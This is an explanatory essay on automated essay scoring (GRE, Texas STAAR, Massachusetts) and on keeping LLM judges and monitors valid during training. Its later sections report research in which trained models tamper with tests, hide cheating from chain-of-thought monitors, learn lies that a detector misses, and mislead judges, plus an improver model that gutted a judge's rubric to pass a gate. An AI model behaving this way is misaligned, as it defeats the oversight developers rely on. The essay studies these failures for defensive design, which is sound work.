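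ETS originally considered letting e-rater replace one of the two human readers on each GRE essay. It tested the idea on more than 750,000 essays, and the average human and machine scores were almost identical for most groups of test takers. There were two main exceptions. E-rater scored test takers in China up to 0.60 standard deviations higher than human readers did on one type of essay, and African American test takers up to 0.18 standard deviations lower on another.

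Averaging the two scores equally would have passed on half of each difference, up to 0.30 and 0.09 standard deviations. ETS chose the check instead and found no concerning group differences with it. Later research suggested that e-rater penalized grammatical errors too lightly, scored long essays too high and sometimes gave content too little weight. Applying the same correction to every essay couldn't have removed the group differences, because e-rater scored one group too high and another too low.

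The case for averaging is that human scores are noisy. Wendler and Bridgeman report how closely one person's scores correlated with a second person's and with e-rater's:

| Essay type | Second person | e-rater |
|---|---|---|
| GRE, analyze an argument | 0.79 | 0.76–0.79 |
| GRE, analyze an issue | 0.74 | 0.79–0.80 |
| TOEFL, independent task | 0.70 | 0.76–0.77 |

On two of the three types, e-rater predicted a person's score better than another person did. An average of a human and a machine score can therefore be more reliable than a single human score. The check discards the machine score whenever the two scores are close, so an essay with a human score of 4 gets a 4 whether the machine gives it 3.6 or 4.4. But correlations can't reveal a constant bias, since adding half a point to every machine score would leave them unchanged.

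The check also saves less work than averaging. With its narrow limit of 0.5, ETS expected 41 percent of issue essays and 47 percent of argument essays to need more than one human reader. Issue essays would therefore need an average of at least 1.41 human readings each, and argument essays at least 1.47, compared with 2 under the old system.

In 2017, when the GRE still used the check, ETS researchers Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman compared six ways of calculating the score in *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section* and recommended replacing the check with a combination of human and machine scores. A developer who follows this advice should first measure the bias for each group, because any remaining bias will affect the results.

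Another advantage of averaging is that every student goes through the same procedure. Measurement Incorporated's *The Quest for Consistency* argues that it is unfair to give only some students a second reading. In its example, two students write answers of similar quality. One happens to be in the 20 percent that two people read, and when the readers give 0 and 1, a supervisor settles on 1. If the other student's only reader gives a 0, nobody questions it. The GRE's check is less arbitrary because the extra reading depends on whether the reader and the machine disagree, rather than on chance. But if both make the same mistake, the student still doesn't get the extra reading.

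### Texas: people score what the machine is unsure about

Texas began using an automated engine in December 2023 to score written answers in its state exams, STAAR. A redesign had increased the number of written answers six- or sevenfold. According to The Texas Tribune (2024), the state hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 but expected to need fewer than 2,000 the next year.

The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes how an automated engine scored 9.69 million answers to reading and writing questions. People replaced the engine's score on 28.2 percent of them, including a random sample of about a tenth of all answers, answers with unusual features, and answers on which the engine had low confidence. To measure confidence, a separate model estimated how likely the engine's score was to match a person's, and the lowest tenth went to a human scorer.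 The state retrained the engine on that spring's answers and applied this rule to both versions, so about 16 percent of all answers went to people because of low confidence.

This threshold fixes the share of answers that go to people, but it doesn't limit errors. If the engine became worse on every question, a tenth of the answers would still go to people. A threshold based on how much harm each kind of error does, as in the section on escalation, would send more.

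The confidence scores did pick out harder answers:

| Short answers | Two people agree | Engine agrees with the final human score |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 84.8% | 87.1% |
| Low confidence | 78.9% | 72.5% |

But I estimate from these averages that the low-confidence answers contained less than two fifths of the cases in which the engine and a person would differ. On the short answers that the engine scored alone, a person would have given a different score about one time in ten. People disagree with one another at least as often, but these students had no way of knowing that a different scorer might have helped them.

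Before any of this, simple rules gave some essays a zero, such as those of eight words or fewer and those copied mostly from the exam itself. About one essay in ten received a zero this way. These essays didn't go to human scorers, so the random sample couldn't show whether the rules had made mistakes.

A common worry is that the engine will score unusual writing too low. A former grader told The Austin Chronicle that this would happen to a student who writes in a flowery way. The engine sends answers with many unfamiliar words to expert scorers, but in spring 2024 those experts gave 97 to 100 percent of them a zero. That check mostly caught gibberish or similar failures, so it is weak protection for a good writer with an unusual style. Essays that the engine flagged for odd scores received a much wider range of human scores, which made those reviews more useful.

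### What the rescoring requests show

Schools can ask Texas to have a person rescore an answer. *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) reports that thousands of reading results improved after such reviews. According to figures from that investigation given in Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026), requests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. In 2026 the state raised more than 13,300 scores, about one for every five requests.

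The engine had given 58 percent of the scores that went up, and people had given 42 percent. People score only about a quarter of the answers, so their scores were overrepresented among the increases. This doesn't prove that the engine is more accurate, because people receive the answers that are hard for the engine to score, and schools choose which scores to challenge.

Some scores would also rise after any second reading, because human scorers often disagree. Schools have little reason to challenge a score that is too high, so the requests provide almost no information about false acceptances. The random sample measures overall accuracy better, although the requests are more useful for finding individual students who deserve more points.

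### Massachusetts: a fault that a teacher noticed

*More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) reports that a technical fault led to wrong scores on about 1,400 of 750,000 essays in the 2025 Massachusetts state exams. The state had sent preliminary results to school districts so that they could report problems. In mid-July, a teacher at an elementary school in Lowell noticed that some scores didn't match the essays. A district official regraded three of them and found that two were off by one or two points. The third had received 0 out of 7, and the official gave it a 6. The testing contractor then found the fault and rescored the affected essays.

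Massachusetts had two safeguards that might have caught this earlier. Under one, an essay goes to a person if the machine can't score it, according to the state's education department (Massachusetts DESE, 2024). But here the machine did produce a score, so a rule of this kind would not have applied.

People also rescored 10 percent of the essays as a check. If that sample was random, it should have included about 140 of the 1,400 faulty essays. These would have been easy to miss in an average because they made up only 0.2 percent of the sample, and people and machines disagree far more often than that for ordinary reasons. But a gap of six points out of seven is unusually large, so a system that lists the largest gaps as well as calculating average agreement would have a much better chance of finding such a fault.

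The teacher could find the error because they knew the students' work and could see both the essays and the scores. Releasing preliminary results to schools takes little effort, and teachers' errors are largely independent of the machine's. But this safeguard works only if somebody checks the scores, and a score that is wrong by one point is much less likely to attract attention than a zero for a good essay.

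### Small errors near a pass mark

State officials stress that the Texas engine is not a chatbot, so its record is weak evidence about graders built on large language models, which companies now sell to schools. Much of the evidence for commercial AI graders comes from the companies themselves. For example, CoGrader announced in EdTech Chronicle's *CoGrader’s Texas STAAR AI Grader Scores Essays Within One Point* (2026) that its grader came within one point of the official score on 98.3 percent of 1,764 Texas answers.

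Agreement within one point can make a grader look more accurate than it is. On a scale from 0 to 2, a grader that gives every answer a 1 is always within one point of the human score. Even on longer scales, close agreement is much more common than exact agreement. In the random sample, the Texas engine came within one point of the human score on 87 to 93 percent of essays, depending on the question and the quality it was scoring, but matched the score exactly on only 49 to 61 percent.

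The harm from a one-point error depends on how the score is used. If a teacher uses it to decide what to explain again, the error matters little. But if the score determines whether a student passes, it acts as a gate, and being off by even one point can change the result.

Suppose marks on an exam average 60 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 12, and the pass mark is 50. If a grader takes two points off every mark, the order of the students stays the same and the marks still correlate perfectly with the correct ones. But everyone who deserved between 50 and 52 fails, which is about 5 percent of all students if the correct marks follow a normal distribution.

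Compression towards the middle is harder to notice because it needn't change the average. Suppose a grader on a scale from 0 to 6 shrinks every score's distance from 3 by a fifth:

| Deserved score | Score given |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 5.2 | 4.8 |

Compression does the most damage when the pass mark is far from the middle of the scale. With a pass mark of 3, nobody's result changes. But if a distinction requires a 5, every student who deserves between 5 and 5.5 misses it, and with a pass mark of 1.5, some students pass who should fail.

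The Texas engine shows this pattern on essays it scores with low confidence. In the random sample, its scores were spread almost as widely as human scores. On the low-confidence essays, they were less spread out for every question, by about 19 percent on average. One likely reason is how the engine combines its two models. Each model gives probabilities for a score of 0, 1 or 2 on language conventions, and the engine adds the two scores and picks the most probable total. If both models assign equal probability to all three scores, the most probable total is 2 out of 4, because three combinations add up to 2 while only one adds up to 0 and only one to 4. The engine therefore tends to give middling scores when its confidence is low.

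This compression didn't affect the final results because human scores replaced the engine's on those essays. In a system without that step, it would affect students' final scores. Before using any AI grader near a pass mark, a school should compare its scores with human scores near that mark and send the closest cases to a person, even when the grader's confidence is high.

### Grades built from successive gates

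A developer can ask a language model for a grade directly or build the grade from several yes/no questions. *Grading the Unannotated* (Veys, Gasco and Decorte, 2026) compared the two methods in the WorkRB challenge. The task was to judge how well skills from a standard list match sentences in job advertisements, but the same design could grade an essay.

Their grader asks four questions in order, and the first "no" fixes the grade:

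| Question | Grade if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Does the skill belong to the same field of work? | 0 |
| Does the sentence mention or imply the activity? | 1 |
| Is the skill neither too broad nor too minor? | 2 |
| Does it mean the same as a skill that a person had already chosen? | 3 |

A skill that passes all four gates gets a 4. For the last two questions, a different language model reviewed the pairs that reached them, and a pair passed only if both models agreed, so the second model could lower a grade but never raise one. It reviewed 31,557 pairs and lowered the grades of 6,449, or about one in five. The second review added only about 1 percent to the number of model calls.

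Veys and colleagues then had a human expert grade 280 pairs without seeing the machine's grades. They also asked the first model to grade the same pairs in a single step. Because the expert couldn't see which skills people had already chosen, the comparison treats grades 3 and 4 as the same:

| Method | Same grade as the expert | Too generous | Too strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successive gates | 58.6% | 29% | 12% |
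| Single step, with reasons | 52.5% | 25% | 22% |
| Single step, grade only | 46.1% | 22% | 32% |

The gated grades matched the expert's more often than the single-step grades did, though some of the gain may come from the second model, which the single-step grades didn't use. But the gated grades' errors were also more one-sided. They were too generous more than twice as often as they were too strict, even though the second model could only lower grades. The sample exaggerates this tendency because it had a much larger share of high grades than the full set of pairs, and only a high grade can be much too generous.

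Consistent leniency does little harm to Veys and colleagues' rankings, but in an exam with a pass mark it would pass students who should fail. The single-step grader that gave reasons made more errors, but its errors in the two directions nearly cancelled out, so it might give a more accurate pass rate while being wrong about more individual students.

A reviewer that can only lower grades makes sense when the main concern is grades that are too high. As with vetoes, each added reviewer will also mark down some good work. Schools use an appeal system such as the one in Texas for the opposite purpose, to get scores raised. Anyone running an exam with both would need to measure both kinds of error, because a count of lowered or raised grades doesn't show how many of the changes were right.

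The order of the gates also matters, because a wrong "no" at the first gate takes all four points from a perfect answer, while a wrong "no" at the last takes only one. The Texas essay rubric has an early gate like this, since an essay that gets 0 for ideas also gets 0 for language conventions. If an essay deserves 4 out of 6 for ideas and 3 out of 4 for conventions, a mistaken 0 for ideas means the student loses all 7 points instead of 4. It would make sense for a person to read every essay that fails an early gate but looks good by other measures, such as length and grammar.

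## Keeping a judge valid while models adapt to it

A judge's error rates hold only for the kind of answers it was tested on. When the model that writes the answers changes, the error rates can change too, even if the judge stays the same. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had language models check answers without seeing the correct solutions, and found that stronger models make mistakes that are harder to spot. One checker, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68 percent of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17 percent of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B.

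Suppose the weaker model gets 50 of 100 problems wrong and the stronger one gets 20 wrong. The checker passes 16 of the weaker model's wrong answers and about 17 of the stronger model's, so about as many mistakes get through with either model. If it also accepts 90 percent of correct answers from both models, Youden's index falls from 0.58 to 0.07, and a policy would learn very little from its verdicts. A better checker may not solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues found cases in which GPT-4o helped no more than a 7-billion-parameter checker when strong models wrote the answers.

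These figures compare different models, not one policy at different stages of training. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has directly measured this shift during reinforcement learning for checkers with an answer key. The evidence for other judges is more direct. In one run they cite, the policy's own majority vote supplied the reward, and the share of correct rewards fell from about 80 to 48 percent within 260 steps while the reward kept rising. In a medical study, the share of newly credited criteria that were credited wrongly grew from 39 to 65 percent with a weak judge but showed no such trend with a strong one.

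A judge can lose accuracy even when it isn't part of the reward. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) tested a monitor that looks for cheating in a model's written reasoning. In two of three environments, the monitor's accuracy fell sharply when the model trained only on the task. Adding the monitor to the reward lowered its accuracy further in all three. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that monitors missed much of the cheating that models had learned from a faulty task reward, and that a stronger monitor was only slightly better.

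It is sensible to evaluate a policy with a second judge, but that judge may have the same weaknesses as the one used in training. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained policies against small judges that imitated a larger one. When the small judges reasoned before scoring, the policies produced misleading outputs that also earned high scores from the larger judge. These outputs also deceived GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. A policy based on the small Llama-3.1-8B won about 90 percent of its creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash, so anyone who looked only at the scores would have concluded that the training had worked.

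### Training on a detector or holding it back

Suppose a developer has a detector for a serious fault, such as a habit of cheating on tests. It fails 90 percent of faulty models and passes 90 percent of sound ones. The developer tests two candidate models, one sound and one faulty, without knowing which is which. If only one passes, it is the sound one 81 times out of 82.

Suppose the developer had trained both models to pass. Training favors changes that make a pass more likely, and hiding the fault may take a smaller change than removing it. Both models could then pass, and the result would not show which one is sound.

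*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (MacDermott, 2025) applies this argument to a developer whose training methods produce a sound model only 10 percent of the time. If the developer uses the same detector only after training, a model that passes has a 50 percent chance of being sound. If the developer trains on the detector instead, and models can easily learn to evade it, the chance probably stays near 10 percent. MacDermott compares this to looking for a French speaker. A stranger who can translate a phrase on the spot probably speaks French, but if you advertise a prize for translating it, people will look it up.

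The two uses also differ in how much selection they apply. A training run like those in the Jev experiments uses scores for 76,800 responses, and each score can influence the policy. A final check on three candidates produces three verdicts. But a developer who keeps retrying can turn the check back into a form of training. Suppose the developer makes a small change after each failure and tests the model again. If these changes never repair the fault, and each gives a faulty model a fresh 10 percent chance of passing, the results are:

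| Tries allowed per model | Sound models that pass | Faulty models that pass | Chance that a passing model is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 99% | 19% | 37% |
| 5 | Over 99.9% | 41% | 21% |
| 20 | Nearly 100% | 88% | 11% |

After 20 tries, a pass means almost nothing. A developer who used the detector's output to choose the changes would probably get there sooner.

Throwing the failed model away and starting again with an independent method avoids this problem, because a model that passes still has a 50 percent chance of being sound, however many earlier models failed. But real methods share assumptions, data and designers, so each failure should lower the developer's confidence in the remaining methods, as noted in a reply to MacDermott, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* (2025). Suppose it is equally likely that a fifth of the methods work or that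 none do. A model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50 percent chance of being sound, but one that passes after five others have failed has only a 34 percent chance.

The reply also argues that training on the detector is sometimes better. The odds that a passing model is sound are

odds before the test × (pass rate of sound models / pass rate of faulty models)

Holding the detector back from training keeps it useful as a test, but training on it might raise the share of models that are sound. If training raised that share from 10 to 60 percent and made the detector useless, a passing model would have a 60 percent chance of being sound, compared with 50 percent for one that passes the held-back test. Such an improvement is more plausible early in training, before the model is capable enough to evade the detector. Holding the detector back is also expensive. Only 18 percent of models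 pass the held-back test, so a developer would need between five and six full training runs on average to get one that does.

MacDermott accepts that holding a detector back from training can't make up for a bad set of methods. For example, if 1 percent of models are sound and sound models are only twice as likely to pass as faulty ones, a model that passes has about a 2 percent chance of being sound.

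*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) points out that developers already train on imperfect signs of good behavior, such as a judge's assessment of an answer. It proposes using some detectors in training and keeping others only for evaluation. The held-back detectors should differ as much as possible from those used in training, because a policy that learns to deceive one language-model judge may also deceive others.

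### Monitors and lie detectors in the reward

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an experiment that made a detector part of the reward. Baker and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI penalized a coding model when a monitor found signs of cheating in its reasoning. The model learned to cheat without making it obvious there.

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) found that whether a policy learns to be honest or to evade the detector depends on the detector and the training method. A truthful answer earned 1 point, an undetected lie earned 2, and a detected lie earned −1. After GRPO training, the policy lied in 8 percent of its answers when the detector caught 95 percent of lies, and in 93 percent of its answers when the detector caught 57 percent.

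If the weaker detector had caught lies at random, a lie would have scored an average of 0.29 points, compared with 1 for the truth. Honesty would have scored higher against any detector that caught more than a third of lies at random. The policy scored higher by lying because it learned which lies the detector would miss.

A strong KL penalty made honesty more likely by keeping the policy close to an honest starting model. Direct preference optimization, which learns from a fixed set of answers, also helped. It kept lies below 25 percent at realistic detection rates, probably because the policy couldn't try new lies and learn which ones worked. Cundy and Gleave recommend using a held-out monitor to check whether the policy has adapted to the one used in training.

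Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested monitors on a small Qwen3 model that could pass coding tasks by tampering with the tests. When flagged answers received a simple penalty, the model still ended up cheating in most runs. Artificial monitors that made random errors and were 70 or 90 percent accurate did as well as or better than the real monitors, even though the real ones were at least as accurate before training. Four language-model judges had similar accuracy before training, but the policy trained with the most capable one solved 19.4 percent of test problems, while the policy trained with the judge used in most of the experiments solved 12.7 percent.

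The evasion also worked against judges that weren't used in training. In three runs, the training judge's accuracy fell by 43 percent, and the accuracy of three other judges fell by 30 to 34 percent. Those three judges came from different developers, so using another company's model for the final check would have given limited protection.

Wong and colleagues also compared gates and weights. One version subtracted a penalty in proportion to the monitor's score, another subtracted a fixed penalty above a threshold, and a third dropped flagged answers from training. Stronger penalties suppressed more cheating, but they also increased the reward for evading the monitor. When the proportional penalty had twice the weight of the reward for a correct answer, 40 percent of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers. Light penalties failed because cheating still increased the reward. Dropping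 flagged answers stopped the policy from changing its internal activations to evade a probe, but the policy still learned kinds of cheating that the probe didn't detect. Dropping answers didn't help when the monitor was a language-model judge.

Careful design can make a judge penalty much more effective. In a task where the policy wrote biographies and could get a higher reward by inventing facts, a simple judge penalty had no effect. A stronger judge with a lower threshold, combined with easier training problems, cut the rate of fabrication by 86 percentage points compared with training without a monitor.

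After a model is trained against a monitor, a low monitor score is weak evidence that its behavior has changed. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) trained several policies against monitors of their reasoning. The median monitor score was zero in every run, yet the share of answers that involved cheating ranged from 9 to 94 percent. Only separate program tests that the policy couldn't see revealed the difference.

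Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) report more encouraging results in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*. They built a monitor from a coding model's internal activations before reinforcement learning had taught the model to cheat, then left the monitor unchanged. On 553 answers from the model after this training, the monitor caught every answer labelled as cheating and raised 14 false alarms, ten of which involved some reasoning about an exploit. It still worked after training that used it in the reward, but it raised no alarms after training that penalized its score directly in the loss. Zhou and Tao's runs show that such an absence of alarms needs a separate check.

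A weak monitor may also be more useful for locating a behavior than for penalizing it. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), a policy trained with penalties learned to cheat in ways the monitor couldn't detect. The alternative was to use the monitor to confine cheating to certain parameters and then remove those parameters, much as Shilov and colleagues did with unwanted topics. This improved task performance without making the policy more likely to cheat.

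### What should hold the final gate

A policy that can learn to persuade one language model may also learn to persuade another, so using a second language model as the last gate is risky. When the requirement is precise enough, a deterministic check is harder to influence because its result doesn't depend on how persuasive an answer sounds.

Wang and Kong (2026), in *Local-First RSI*, compared the two in a small self-improvement loop. One model proposed new instructions for another model that condensed text, and a gate decided which changes to keep. The deterministic gate checked whether required items and rules survived in the condensed text, and applied a statistical test to the change in score. The alternative was a language-model judge with 32 billion parameters. Over three trials, the researchers mixed three genuine improvements with 11 decoys designed to impress a judge without improving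 the result:

| Gate | Decoys kept | Genuine improvements kept |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic check | 0 of 11 | 3 of 3 |
| Language-model judge | 8 of 11 | 0 of 3 |

In the first trial, the genuine change raised the measured score by 1.07 points on a 0-to-2 scale, while the judge's rating fell slightly. The comparison favors the deterministic check because the same kind of check defined what counted as an improvement. It also covers only one kind of task and a few styles of decoy, and a stronger judge might do better. Still, a judge that keeps decoys and passes over real improvements would send such a loop in the wrong direction.

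Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, argues for the same order of authority after running automatic prompt improvement for contract review and other work. A proposed change must pass mechanical checks and a review by a language-model judge. The system then applies the change and keeps it only if the measured pass rate doesn't fall. The judge can reject a change, but it can't overrule a mechanical rejection. The system still needs the judge because mechanical rules can't distinguish an instruction that teaches a general lesson from one that memorizes a test case.

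A mechanical gate can also fail badly. In an early version of Wahi's system, one model was meant to improve the instructions of a second model, the judge, which rated code from 1 to 5. The first model replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped returning ratings, so the software filled in a 3 every time. The 3s happened to be closer to the human average than the original ratings, and the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The gate approved the change because it checked only the error. A rule that rejected missing ratings would have caught this, but someone would have had to anticipate the problem to write that rule.

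The same limit applies to much more rigorous checks. Gupta and Joshi point out that the proof checker Lean certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matches the intended problem. In another study they cite, for 28.5 percent of sampled software tasks, an attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. Deterministic checks can enforce a spending limit, compare an answer with a key or run protected tests, but they can't determine whether medical advice is clear enough for a frightened parent. For requirements like that, a person or a held-back judge has to make the final decision, with deterministic checks as an additional veto.

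Wahi also describes two safeguards for any final gate. The first limits the number of retries, because a model that keeps receiving a grader's objections may learn to satisfy the grader rather than do the task. Wahi's system allows three attempts and then restores the last good version. The second adds test cases that no honest system can pass, so that a perfect score is a sign of cheating. In one test, agents scored 100 percent by reading stored answer keys, though their true score was 68 percent.

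### A maintenance routine

The four-stage procedure that Lee and colleagues used for Jev makes a practical starting point:

| When | What to do |
|---|---|
| Before training | Fix the judge's question and threshold, and measure its errors on labelled answers |
| During training | Score the policy's answers with two reference judges that never supply the reward |
| Near the end of training | Have people label a fresh sample, including answers the judge confidently passed |
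| After a version update | Repeat the offline checks, retest the old threshold and run training with the new version |
| After replacing the judge | Repeat every stage |

Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both of the judge's error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. Fifty labelled wrong answers at each point would be enough to detect a fall in the detection rate from 68 to 17 percent. Detecting a fall from 68 to 60 percent would take several hundred.

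A second reference judge can reveal a problem that the first misses. Lee and colleagues used an open classifier called WildGuard as the reward. The rate of harmful answers that WildGuard confidently passed showed no clear change when Qwen3Guard was the reference judge, but it rose from 0.95 to 2.01 percent in one of two runs when gpt-oss-120b was. Most of the answers behind this rise began as refusals but then gave the requested content, and Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such answers unsafe.

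The developer should track confident misses both as a share of harmful answers and as a share of all answers. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are harmful at the start of training, and the judge confidently passes 10 of them. Later, only 10 of 1,000 are harmful, and the judge confidently passes 5. It now misses half of the harmful answers instead of a tenth, but users would see half as many misses. Most of the Jev runs with a probability reward followed this pattern. The rising share of harmful answers missed shows that the judge has become less useful for finding the remaining harm, even though the policy has become safer.

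When an audit finds an exploitable error, repairing the judge may still leave it open to other exploits. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that its developers retrained on known exploits. Its false acceptances during policy training fell from an average of 655 to 42 per run, but a new search found exploits that still worked between 9 and 31 percent of the time. Each repair therefore needs to be tested with a new round of attacks. If the main judge has a serious fault, occasionally using a trusted checker isn't enough either. In one experiment they cite, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed when a perfect checker was used on every tenth training step, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step.

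A developer who has kept the labelled answers can check a version update cheaply. When Jev changed from version 1.13 to 1.14, Lee and colleagues rescored 4,324 items for $0.14. The two versions agreed on 98.2 to 99.3 percent of items in each dataset. Even 99 percent agreement would leave about 43 changed verdicts, enough to hide a large change in the number of confident misses, so the developer should count those misses separately. The old version had 30 and the new version had 29.

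Their rule was to set the threshold at the lowest confidence at which the judge was right at least 95 percent of the time on 100 labelled items. The old threshold of 0.93 still met the 95 percent standard, so they kept it. Reapplying the rule would have lowered the threshold to 0.86 because of only one or two items, and fewer cases would have gone to review even though the judge had not really improved. A replacement judge needs a new threshold because its confidence scores may mean something different. The same rule gave WildGuard a threshold of 0.99.
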